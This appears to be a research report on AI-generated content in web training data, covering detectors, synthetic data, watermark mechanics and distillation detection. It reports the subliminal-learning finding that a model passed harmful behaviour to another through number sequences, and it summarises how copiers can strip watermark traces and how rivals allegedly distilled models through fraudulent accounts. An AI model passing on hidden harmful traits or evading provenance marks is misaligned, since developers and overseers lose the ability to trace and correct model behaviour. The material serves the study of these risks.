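Other teams have sampled the web differently. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used English pages from Common Crawl. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive to find newly published pages. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites and counted only those whose prose was mostly generated. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported an analysis by Graphite, a search-marketing firm,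 of 65,000 web addresses.

| Study | Sample | Period | Generated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with no English | August 2026 | 17.0% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
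| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | First half of 2025 | About 35% |
| He and Govindan | English sites, mostly generated | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |
| Axios | New articles | 2025 | About half |

Shares are higher among new pages because a crawl also picks up many pages that predate ChatGPT. The gap between 10% and 32.8% for English pages is harder to explain, since both teams ran Open Pangram on the same archive. According to its published methodology, Pew Research Center used a setting that flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so that setting was probably stricter and missed more generated pages. But even if it missed half of them, the formula would raise 10% only to about 18%. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login pages and menus. A developer would discard those too, so 32.8% is probably closer to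 the share a developer has to clean, but neither figure is settled.

### Choosing when and where to collect

The simplest control is a cut-off date. A Common Crawl snapshot from 2021 contains almost no text from modern language models, and developers don't need a detector to know that. But a cut-off also excludes everything people have written since.

Picking out older pages from a newer crawl is less reliable. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples stated a publication date, and a site's age is weak evidence of who writes it now. Among the mostly generated sites that He and Govindan found in Bing's search results, about two thirds had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some had changed hands or purpose. CGS.org belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, in 1997 and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Other sites kept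 the same name but changed their methods. On 883 sites with enough pages from both periods, Binoculars flagged 5.4% of the pages from before ChatGPT as generated and 65.3% of the later ones.

A developer can also favour trustworthy sites, as Norvig said Google did in 2014. This still helps, since Visokay and colleagues estimated that 11.6% of pages on the most heavily linked sites were generated, compared with 27.5% on the least linked and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. But the two least-linked groups of sites hold 70% of the pages. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a Louisville dog-walking service and a French roofing contractor, who may well know things that aren't on any university site. A developer who drops such sites loses rare material that the filtering is meant to protect.

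A developer that licenses data can hold the supplier responsible for it. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, mentions licensed data in its V4 model card. But a licence doesn't guarantee that a person wrote the text. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025, in which about 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly at small local papers. Developers also have to check writing they commission, because some crowd workers hand the job to a chatbot.

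### Filtering for quality and repetition

Quality filters remove poorly written or unreadable pages, such as those that repeat the same lines or contain few ordinary words. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. Together they remove much of the crude automated content, like thousands of product pages built from one template, but little of the fluent generated prose.

He and Govindan's figures show that generated content can pass quality filters. To make their detector more accurate, they first applied the quality filter from Dolma, an open collection of training text, and discarded pages that mostly repeated other pages on the same site. Of the sites that still had at least 15 pages, they classified 20.9% as mostly generated. The remaining sites included 18 that shared one advertising account and had published over 290,000 posts between them, with each site crediting its posts to a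 single invented author.

DeepSeek writes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it filters "batched auto-generated and templated content" out of its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse. The final collection exceeds 32 trillion tokens. This is direct evidence that a major developer worries about collapse and works to prevent it. However, the wording describes mass-produced pages and does not clearly cover a blogger's article that a chatbot wrote.

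Filters can also target features typical of one kind of system's output. OpenAI used this approach in 2022 for Whisper, a speech-recognition system trained on 680,000 hours of audio and matching transcripts from the internet. Many of the transcripts came from older speech-recognition systems, and OpenAI did not want Whisper to learn their style. Those systems often left out commas, question marks and paragraph breaks, or wrote everything in capitals or in lower case, so OpenAI wrote rules to remove transcripts with such features. After training a first model, its researchers inspected the sources on which that model made the most errors and found machine-made captions that the rules had missed. The rules worked because the older systems were crude. Whisper itself produces commas and capital letters, so its transcripts would pass many of them.

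*No Model Required* (2026) proposes a more general filter for repeated rounds of fine-tuning. The filter estimates a text's predictability without a language model, using the length of passages that repeat earlier ones. In the paper's experiments, it preserved vocabulary and reduced repetition, while a standard filter based on a model's own probabilities had no significant effect on the variety of the text. Some human writing is also predictable, so the filter is better suited to slowing collapse than to identifying who wrote a text.

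### Detecting AI text and images

Trained detectors look for generated content directly, but they need updating as generators change. He and Govindan built their method in mid-2025, when Binoculars could recognise the sites they had made with the website builder Wix. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, the same method recognised none of 67 new sites. It also missed every test site they had made with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3, though they tested only seven sites per model.

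A commercial detector from Pangram did far better, correctly classifying all 660 new Wix posts and all 660 human pages in a small test, but its price was an obstacle. He and Govindan calculated that classifying 100,000 sites, at 15 pages each, would cost over $100,000 with Pangram's detector, while Binoculars had cost about $300. An average Common Crawl snapshot has about 1.6 billion pages with enough text to judge. At the same rates, screening all of them would cost more than $100 million with Pangram and about $320,000 with Binoculars. A large developer wouldn't pay the list price, because it could train a classifier on the latest output of its own and rival models and pay mainly for computing. The companies that train the largest models can therefore afford a decent detector more easily than a university group can.

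Short generated texts are also harder to detect. In a test cited by He and Govindan, the detector Binoculars missed 4% of generated texts of 256 tokens and 20% of those of 128 tokens. Product reviews and forum replies are often even shorter.

Image developers describe much stricter cleaning than DeepSeek does. Meituan, the Chinese delivery company, found that even a small share of generated images gave its model's pictures a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. According to the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), such images sped up early training but gave the model a narrow style that later training could not fully undo. Meituan built its own detector and removed all the generated images it could find from a collection that ended up at 1.2 billion samples. Tencent went further, according to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). It used a detector and also removed every image from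 any source with a high proportion of generated ones, since a detector that misses some images on a bad site will probably miss others there. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, lists three more image models whose developers used dedicated classifiers for the same purpose.

Image detectors also work less well on newer generators. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) compares detectors on generators released in different years. Its score is the chance that a detector rates a random generated image as more suspicious than a random real one. One existing detector's score fell from 99% on generators from 2022 or earlier to 79% on those from 2026. The score of the paper's own detector, SaySee, fell only from nearly 100% to 95%. At a fixed threshold, SaySee still missed almost a quarter of the generated images in the newest test sets and wrongly flagged 1.5%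 of the real ones.

#### Screening a whole batch

A developer doesn't need a verdict on every document if it can tell which batches are bad. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a batch on three measurements. These are the variety of its vocabulary, how sharply the frequency of word sequences drops from common to rare ones, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. Generated text should show less variety, fewer rare sequences and less disagreement. The score is the distance between the batch and a reference sample from before generative AI:

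score = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f stands for the batch's three measurements, μ for their averages in the reference sample, and Σ for how much they normally vary, separately and together. A batch scores high if it differs from human text by more than human texts usually differ from one another. Contracts and computer code are repetitive even when people write them, so each kind of text has its own reference sample.

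The false positive rate depended heavily on how Myakala and colleagues set the threshold. They aimed for 5%, but their first method flagged 21% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical batches. Setting the threshold on a separate sample of clean text brought the rate to between 4.4% and 6.7% in every category. They had generated all of these test texts except the code from templates.

The rest of the evidence is thin, as the researchers admit. On crude, handwritten fake text, vocabulary variety alone ranked batches by contamination slightly better than the full score did. The researchers also fine-tuned a small model on a contaminated collection containing eight invented facts, to see whether cleaning would help it learn them. The model learned them almost perfectly without any cleaning, and removing three quarters of the batches deleted some of the facts. Running the three language models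 on one processor core took thousands of hours per billion tokens. SynthSentry is an interesting design, but the researchers have not yet shown that it benefits a trained model.

#### Searching past output

A developer also has logs of what its own systems have written. It could compare each new crawl with these logs and remove any matches, with almost no risk of removing human text if the match is long. This would catch copied and lightly edited output, but a simple search would miss heavily rewritten text. The logs would also lack output from customers who had arranged for the company to keep no records or who ran an open-weight model on their own machines. The developer would have to store and search an enormous number of private conversations. Like a private watermark, the logs can't be used to identify text from other companies' systems.

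### Why developers also make synthetic data

Developers filter generated text out of their crawls, but they also deliberately add large amounts of it to their training data. They do this because the supply of good human writing is not keeping pace with demand, and a model can produce the kinds of examples that are missing. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) write in *NeMo Data Designer* that rephrased and augmented web text commonly contributes between tens of billions and trillions of tokens to a model's initial training.

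Rephrasing means giving a model a human-written page and asking for the same content in another form, such as a textbook passage or a set of questions and answers. Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, training more than 1,000 language models. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds natural web text reached a given error 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Rephrased text alone was no faster than natural text. Training only on textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch led to notably higher error on many kinds of text.

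For mathematics and programming, developers generate problems whose answers a program can check. They also use distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) combines the two to teach models to use a computer's command line. DeepSeek-V3.2, the teacher, produced both tasks and attempted solutions. Where tests were available, the researchers experimented with keeping only the attempts that passed.

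NVIDIA's NeMo Data Designer, which the company has used in developing its Nemotron models, generates data in a series of steps. To produce examples of questions translated into SQL, the language for querying databases, one step picks a database layout, the next writes a question about it, and a third writes the query. A program then checks that the query is valid, and another model grades it. The developer reviews small samples and revises the instructions until the results are good enough to generate the full set. Each rejected example includes a record of the check it failed.

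### What is wrong with accidental intake

A developer that makes its own synthetic data knows which model wrote it, from what instructions, and how much of it is in the training mixture, but knows none of this about generated text from a crawl. Developers can exclude most generated content and still use some that they have selected. Meituan, for example, excluded generated images from the earlier stages of training, then allowed a few hand-picked ones at the fine-tuning stage.

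Generated text included by accident can change a developer's chosen training mixture. Suppose a developer follows Kang and colleagues and combines one third rephrased text with two thirds English web text. If 32.8% of the web text is already generated, about 55% of the mixture is generated, well above the 30% that worked best. Some of the pages the developer rephrases will also be machine-written, so the rephrased third no longer reliably carries human knowledge. The model won't necessarily be worse, but the developer is no longer training on the mixture it tested.

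Dolezal and colleagues found that pages their detector classed as generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and much more cheerful in tone. They found no significant evidence that factual accuracy on the web had fallen as the generated share rose, which suggests that generated pages mainly make crawled data less varied.

#### Leaked test questions

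Developers judge models by their scores on standard tests, and those scores mean little if the model saw the questions in training. Generated content can bring test questions into training data, because a model that has memorised a test may reproduce parts of it in an article or in practice problems. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* describes removing every prompt that shared a run of 14 words or word pieces with a question in the chosen test. This check would miss a paraphrased question. Knowing that a page came from an AI system would help a little, but people post test questions online too, so developers would still have to search for the questions.

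The same researchers removed "identity leaks", passages where the teacher model reveals which model it is. If these passages stay in the training data, a company's new assistant may introduce itself as a competitor's product.

#### Traits that pass between models

Subliminal learning gives developers a reason to care where training data came from, even when its content looks harmless. In the owl experiment from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), the training data consisted only of number sequences. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training on them and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another experiment, a model that had learned harmful behaviour passed it on through number sequences, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

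In these experiments, the second model trained on concentrated output from a single source. A web crawl mixes the output of many models with human writing, so the effect there is probably much weaker. The risk is greatest in distillation within one company, where the two models may share a starting point, but in that case the developer already knows which model produced the data.

### How much existing methods achieve

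At the error rates above (72.5% recall and a 4.5% false positive rate), a detector applied to 1,000 English pages, 328 of them generated, would remove roughly 238 generated pages and 30 human ones, or one human page in 22. The generated share would fall from about 33% to about 12%. If harm grows with the square of that share, as in the regression model of Dohmatob and colleagues, filtering once would reduce the harm by about 86%.

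That is a large reduction for a free detector, but it depends on the detector working equally well on all generators. If half of the generated pages came from new models and the detector missed all of them, cleaning would achieve much less, leaving a generated share of about 25%. Among pages with no English, where recall was 36%, the share would fall only from 17% to about 11 or 12%, even if the detector removed no human-written pages.

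Image developers clearly want to keep generated content out, and they use special detectors and give up whole sources of data to do so. Text developers also want to exclude it, but more selectively. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced pages. Companies that buy or make trillions of generated tokens cannot object to machine writing in itself, but they do object to text of unknown quality in unknown amounts. A leading developer with an up-to-date classifier can already remove most of the generated English prose that matters to it. Its tools are much weaker for short texts, less common languages, and the output of a rival's model in the weeks after release, before anyone has retrained a detector to recognise it.

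## How much would a watermark add to data cleaning?

A watermark would close some of these gaps. A developer can detect its own mark from the day it releases a model, in any language, without retraining anything. But marks remain difficult to detect in short texts, and the developer cannot recognise a rival's output unless the rival shares its key. How much a watermark adds to ordinary cleaning therefore depends mostly on how much generated text carries a mark the developer can detect.

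### How SynthID-Text works

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the watermark in Claude models is a version of the same approach. Like Google's 2011 scheme for translations, the approach uses choices between acceptable wordings, but it does so one token at a time.

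A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text changes only how the random pick is made:

1. The program combines the secret key with the last four tokens and turns them into a seed, a number that sets a random number generator.
2. The generator gives each token in the vocabulary several scores, each either 0 or 1. The same key and the same four tokens always produce the same scores.
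3. The program draws candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may fill several places.
4. The candidates meet in random pairs. The higher first score wins in round one, the higher second score in round two, and so on, with ties settled at random. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

Suppose the text so far reads "The walk home was long and", and the program runs three rounds with eight candidates.

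| Word | Probability | Places among the candidates | Scores for rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 50% | 4 | 0, 1, 0 |
| wet | 25% | 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| dull | 12.5% | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| dark | 12.5% | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

In round one, "wet" beats "cold", "dull" beats "cold", "wet" beats "dark", and the last pair is "cold" against "cold", so "cold" advances. In round two, "wet" is paired with "wet" and advances, and "cold" beats "dull". In the final, "wet" beats "cold" and becomes the next word.

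After a different four tokens, the scores would change and "cold" might win. Dathathri and colleagues prove that, averaged over all seeds, each word wins with exactly the probability the model gave it. If the same four tokens recur within a response, the program leaves the mark out at that point, because repeating the same bias can trap the text in a loop. The method still makes different answers to the same question somewhat more alike.

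The experiments generally used 30 rounds. A literal tournament would then need over a billion candidates for each token. Instead, the software can calculate how each round changes the probabilities. On one 7-billion-parameter model, this added 0.57% to the time needed to generate a token.

The detector does not need the language model. For each token in a text, it works out the seed from the key and the four tokens before it, looks up the scores of the token that actually appears, and averages them:

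score = (sum of all the scores) / (m × T)

Here m is the number of rounds and T is the number of tokens. Unmarked text averages about 0.5 because its author chose the words without regard to the scores. The average is slightly higher for marked text because tokens with more ones tend to win. In the example, "wet" contributes an average of 0.67, while "cold" would have contributed 0.33.

Google also tested whether the mark made answers worse for users. It sent a random share of live Gemini queries to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the mark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, people compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance,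 correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Thumbs ratings are a crude measure of quality, but the results are good evidence that a company can mark its text without losing customers to worse answers. Neither study tested whether removing marked text would improve a later model.

### Why length matters

A simpler mark shows how evidence builds up. Suppose the key assigns each word a single score, and marking raises the share of ones from 50% to 55%. The z-score measures how far a count lies above what chance would produce, in standard deviations. For n words it is

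z = (number of ones − n/2) / (√n / 2)

A marked text has about 0.55n ones, so its z-score is about 0.1 × √n. The last column of the table gives recall when the developer sets the threshold so that 1% of unmarked texts exceed it.

| Words | Typical z-score | Chance that unmarked text scores as high | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.4 | 1 in 13 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1 in 1,300 | 80% |
| 2,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 260,000 | 98% |

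SynthID-Text collects more evidence per word because it gives each token many scores, but longer texts are still easier to classify. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a competing watermark from Meta on answers to questions in five languages. The answers averaged about 150 tokens, and the detector recognised 63.3% of them at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That is respectable for such short texts, but it misses more than a third of them.

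#### Code, facts and light edits

A watermark also needs places where more than one word could come next. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached the word "Principia". Only "Mathematica" can follow, so it fills every place in the tournament and wins whatever its scores are. Much computer code is similar because a different symbol would break the program, though comments and some names can vary.

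If only one word in five is a free choice, the simplified mark raises the share of ones to 51% instead of 55%. The detector then needs 25,000 words instead of 1,000 to reach the same z-score. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, which leaves fewer free choices to carry a mark.

A detector can partly compensate by giving more weight to words that were hard to predict. In the TextSeal tests, a small language model estimated how predictable each token was, and weighting tokens by these estimates lowered the typical p-value from about 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in 1.6 million. It also made detection about 16 times slower than the unweighted method, which took 0.007 milliseconds per token. At the unweighted speed, one machine would need about 3,100 hours to check the 1.6 billion usable pages in an average Common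 Crawl snapshot, assuming 1,000 tokens a page, which is a small job for a large developer.

When a chatbot only proofreads a person's writing, it leaves very little for a detector to find. If it changes 30 words in a 1,000-word essay, the simplified mark raises the expected z-score by only 0.1. A mark also weakens when a person edits generated text. When each word's score also depends on the four words before it, as in SynthID-Text, replacing one word disturbs up to five scores. Changing one word in ten at random would leave about 59% of the scores intact and lower the z-score of a 1,000-word text from 3.2 to about 1.9.

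Human text on the same page dilutes the signal too. The 1,000 marked words that score 3.2 alone would score only 1.6 on a page with 3,000 human words. TextSeal's detector addresses this by searching for marked passages within a document. It found a single 400-token passage in documents of 12,000 tokens, whereas a test of the whole text failed beyond about 4,000. Detection was much weaker with the passage split into five scattered pieces. A developer cleaning data could also use such a search to remove the generated passage and keep the rest of the page.

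Watermarks are much easier to detect in images. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's results for a version of its image watermark. After the harshest forms of edits such as cropping, compression and colour changes, the detector still recognised 99.72% of marked images at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### The cleaning calculation

The following example uses invented round numbers to show how coverage, recall and false positives combine. Suppose that 40% of a crawl is generated, that the detector has 80% recall, and that cleaning wrongly removes 1% of human text. If g is the generated share before cleaning, c is coverage, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

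share after cleaning = g(1 − cr) / [g(1 − cr) + (1 − g)(1 − f)]

Out of 1,000 pages, 400 are generated and 600 are written by people. If the developer can read only its own marks, and a quarter of the generated pages carry them, the detector can find only 100 pages, and it removes 80 of them.

| Coverage | Generated pages removed | Generated pages left | Human pages left | Generated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
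| 25% (own marks only) | 80 | 320 | 594 | 35% |
| 90% (nearly all marks) | 288 | 112 | 594 | 16% |

A private mark therefore lowers the generated share only from 40% to 35%, even for a developer responsible for a quarter of all generated content. A perfect detector would barely help, since removing all 100 pages would still leave a share of about 34%. The same is true for images, where recall is already excellent. If harm grows with the square of the generated share, as in the regression model of Dohmatob and colleagues, marking 25% of generated content reduces the harm by about 23%, and marking 90% reduces it by about 84%.

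#### What a mark adds to a classifier

A developer would probably run an ordinary classifier as well, so the useful comparison is between a classifier alone and a classifier with a watermark. On the same 1,000 pages, Open Pangram (72.5% recall and 4.5% false positives in English) would leave 110 generated and 573 human pages, so 16% of the remaining pages would be generated. Reading 90% of all marks would leave the same share, but the classifier discards more human text.

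Suppose the developer then checks the remaining pages for marks, and the two methods miss pages independently. Checking for only its own mark would lower the generated share from 16% to about 13%. If marks covered 90% of generated content, checking for them all would lower the share to about 5%.

The true benefit could be larger or smaller than estimated. Classifiers and watermark detectors both struggle with short texts, so they will often miss the same pages, which makes the estimate too high. Newly released models make it too low, because a classifier may miss nearly all their output until someone retrains it, while a watermark works immediately.

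Marks could add most in languages that classifiers handle badly. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text performed consistently across languages, while a classifier did poorly on languages missing from its training. After filtering with Open Pangram alone, about 12% of the remaining pages with no English would be generated. Also checking for marks would lower that to about 4% if 90% of generated text were marked and 80% of the marks were detected. If a developer could check only for its own mark, and its models produced a quarter of the generated text, the share would fall only to about 10%.

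### False positives at web scale

If 60% of the pages in a snapshot of 1.6 billion are human-written, a filter with a 1% false positive rate removes 9.6 million of them. Rijo explains that Google sets the false positive rate of its image detector well below 1% for this reason.

A developer can lose 1% of its human text without much harm if the losses are spread evenly. But classifiers can wrongly flag writing by some groups, such as non-native speakers, more often than writing by others. A watermark detector's false positives depend on chance matches with a secret key, so they should be spread more evenly across all kinds of writing, provided that the detector counts repeated phrases only once. Sander and colleagues ran the TextSeal detector on one million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and its false positive rate never exceeded the rate they had set.

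But each additional key adds false positives. If twenty companies mark their text with different keys, and a developer checks every page against all twenty at a 1% false positive rate, it will discard about 18% of human pages. To keep total losses near 1%, it must lower the false positive rate for each key to 0.05%. With the simplified mark, this reduces recall on a 1,000-word page from 80% to about 45%. The example with 90% coverage assumes that all the detectors together wrongly remove only 1% of human text, so it needs stronger marks or longer texts than a single private watermark would.

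### Old text and human work

Nobody can add a watermark to text that people have already copied and published. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that text from before a model supported marking may carry no detectable mark. About 24% of crawlable pages already contained AI text when Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, by Visokay and colleagues' estimate. If half of the generated pages in a crawl predate marking, then marking 90% of the newer ones covers only 45% of all generated pages. In the example above, the generated share would fall from 40% to about 30%, instead of to 16%. This problem will shrink as new pages appear, and classifiers can help in the meantime because they work best on text from older models.

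Some marked text is also worth keeping. Anthropic says that a mark shows only that Claude probably processed the text, perhaps to proofread, summarise or translate it. A lightly proofread essay will usually pass as unmarked, which suits a developer that wants human writing. A translation by Claude carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word, even if a person researched and wrote the original. Removing such translations makes sense for a company training a translation system, but a developer that wants rare knowledge in a widely used language could lose the pages it needs.

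The law does not draw a clear line here either. The EU's marking rule exempts AI used for an assistive purpose but does not define the term, as Puccetti (2026) points out in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission. Standard editing and grammar correction might qualify, so companies could treat similar text differently.

A developer could give marked pages less weight instead of deleting them all, or check their quality before deciding. Liu and colleagues suggest that a watermark could also record the model version and a timestamp. The developer could then remove output from an old, error-prone model and keep text from a better one, which an ordinary classifier would not let it do.

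### Traces in models trained on marked text

A watermark's second private use is to show that somebody has trained a model on a company's output. Leading AI companies routinely distil their own large "teacher" models into smaller "students", but their terms of service often forbid customers to train competing models this way. If a watermark makes certain words more common after certain others in the teacher's text, the student may learn some of this pattern.

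In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether a watermark in training text leaves a detectable trace in the model trained on it, which they call "radioactivity". They used a Llama model with 7 billion parameters as the teacher to generate 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers. The watermark favoured a secret quarter of the vocabulary for each token, depending on the two tokens before it. They then fine-tuned the student, an older Llama model of the same size, on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs.

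Running the usual detector on the student's answers works poorly, because the trace appears only after word sequences that occurred in the marked training data. When the student's weights were open, the researchers instead fed it marked text and counted how often the key favoured the token it predicted next, over some 225,000 tokens. When they could only query the student, they used prompts like those in the marked data and counted only tokens that followed sequences likely to have appeared in that data.

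The share of fine-tuning data that had to be marked depended on what the teacher's owner knew and could access. With an open-weight student, marking 5% of the data left a trace detectable at a p-value below 1 in 100,000, even if the owner did not know which texts the student had seen. Without access to the weights, the owner needed about 10% of the data to be marked. If the owner had kept the text it supplied to the copier, 1% was enough with or without access to the weights.

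Pooling so many tokens also makes mistakes more likely. A student model can copy a marked phrase from the test prompt, which looks like a learned preference. Before the researchers excluded these repeats, their question-and-answer test gave average p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never trained on marked text. A company that didn't exclude them could make a false accusation with great confidence.

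#### How long a trace lasts

Later training weakens the trace. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student a second time, on human-written text, the average p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, so the trace was fainter but still clear. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports a less durable effect. Students could learn to produce detectably marked text, but they lost this ability after fine-tuning on normal text, and they needed many examples to learn the marks that distort text least. A specialised test can detect a weaker preference than a student needs to write marked text, which probably explains much of the difference.

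Detection also becomes weaker as the scores depend on more preceding tokens. In the 2024 experiments, with all the training text marked, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, about 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and about 0.04 with four. Longer sequences recur less often, so the student has fewer chances to learn which words follow them.

In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a student model on 200,000 watermarked question-and-answer pairs and tested a million tokens of its output at a time. They found a very strong SynthID-Text trace when the watermark's scores depended on one preceding token, but none when they depended on two or three. Google's published experiments with SynthID-Text used four, which raises doubts about whether a model trained on its marked text would carry a detectable trace. Pan, Liu and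 colleagues also showed that someone copying a model can remove an inherited trace while keeping most of what the student has learned.

The TextSeal researchers, however, did find a trace of SynthID-Text when the watermark used three preceding tokens. They had a 14-billion-parameter teacher model write solutions to mathematics problems, then trained a 3-billion-parameter student on between 1,991 and 2,408 of those solutions. TextSeal, SynthID-Text and a related watermark all left clear traces in the student. The researchers had the student's weights and fed it the solutions it had trained on, while Pan and colleagues looked at ordinary answers to new prompts. Both results can be true if the trace is too faint to see in normal use but detectable by someone with the training text and full access to the model.

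Those conditions are hard to meet, but sometimes realistic. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and a company that has identified a copier's accounts may still have the text it sent them. The mathematics result is also encouraging because copiers want a teacher's reasoning, which might have seemed too constrained to carry much of a watermark. However, while a watermark may expose copying, it does not make the copied text less useful to the student. The student's score on a standard set of school mathematics problems rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80% after training on solutions with each watermark, and to 75.5% after training on unmarked solutions.

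### Is distillation a stronger motive than clean data?

American companies and officials treat distillation as a serious commercial threat. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleged in a joint advisory that six named companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The practice was still spreading in November, and Reuters described it in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) as a way for Chinese developers to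 offset American limits on chip sales.

For a company with a leading model, detecting distillation, where rivals train on its output, is probably a stronger reason to watermark text than cleaning data. A private mark lets the company remove only a small part of the generated text in a crawl, because most of that text comes from other companies. But it is enough for detecting distillation, because the company only needs to recognise its own output. A classifier is a poor substitute, since recognising machine-written text does not show whether a rival trained on it. With a watermark, the company can also pool evidence from thousands of documents, even if each one is too short to classify.

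The benefit is still uncertain. Anthropic identified the accounts in its February report before Claude's text carried a watermark, so a watermark would mainly add evidence about the finished model. Published tests have used small student models, with marked text making up at least 1% of the fine-tuning data. A few billion copied tokens would be about 0.01% of a training set the size of DeepSeek-V4's 32 trillion tokens, but a copier would probably concentrate them in fine-tuning, where their share could be far higher.

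A clear trace of one company's watermark in a rival's model may have an innocent explanation. The rival could have picked it up just by training on the web, particularly if it has no key to filter out the marked text. If 24% of web pages contain AI text and the company's marked output accounts for a quarter of those, about 6% of pages in an ordinary crawl carry its mark. To prove unauthorised distillation, the company would have to show that the trace is stronger than training on the web could explain, or link it to text it had sent to particular accounts.

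The motive also applies only to companies whose models are worth copying, while any developer that trains on the web has some interest in clean data. Sander and colleagues list both uses among the purposes of watermarks like TextSeal, but Anthropic says it uses its own watermark because of EU law.

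## What happens to watermarks in openly released models and tools?

Google can watermark all the text Gemini generates because its customers never receive a copy of the model. They send a question and get back text that already carries the mark. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, however, chooses the software that turns its calculations into text or images, so whether a watermark survives depends on where the developer put it.

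### Three places for a watermark

Developers can add a watermark in three places. The first is a separate program that alters the image or recording after it is generated. The second is the sampling code, which picks each token according to the model's probabilities during generation. SynthID-Text works this way. The third is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model with a watermark in its weights produces certain words or pixel patterns more often, whatever software runs it.

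An open release consists mainly of weights. The developer may publish software with them, but nobody has to use it. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that users of an open model can read its probabilities directly and pick tokens without any watermarking code. They can just as easily skip a separate marking step.

Many people who do this are not hiding anything and may just prefer a faster program whose author never thought about watermarks. According to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation*, Google has published its text watermark for use with software from Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts many open models. This helps operators who want to mark their output, but they still have to switch the watermark on.

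### Stable Diffusion and the tools built on it

Stability AI and its academic partners released the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Their accompanying program generated a picture and then, in a separate step, added an invisible watermark to the pixels. They used an open-source library that includes the detector, so any developer cleaning image data could have checked for the watermark. But people could also run the model with other programs, which could leave out the watermarking step.

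Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 popular image-generation systems. They made at least two images with each and searched the files and the documentation for watermarks, metadata and other machine-readable marks. They found marks in 19 systems, including some that marked only part of their output.

| Kind of system | Tested | With marks |
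|---|---|---|
| Company running its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App using another company's model through an online connection | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App using others' models under its own brand | 15 | 3 |

The Hugging Face group included five of the site's most downloaded image models, and none of them marked its images. All five belonged to Stability AI's Stable Diffusion family or Black Forest Labs' FLUX family. Both developers use the open-source watermark in some of their models, and Stability AI's own web service, DreamStudio, marked its images. The researchers generated the Hugging Face images through a trial window on each model's page, so they tested the site's default set-up rather than the developers' own code. Still, the mark was missing when someone other than the developer ran the model.

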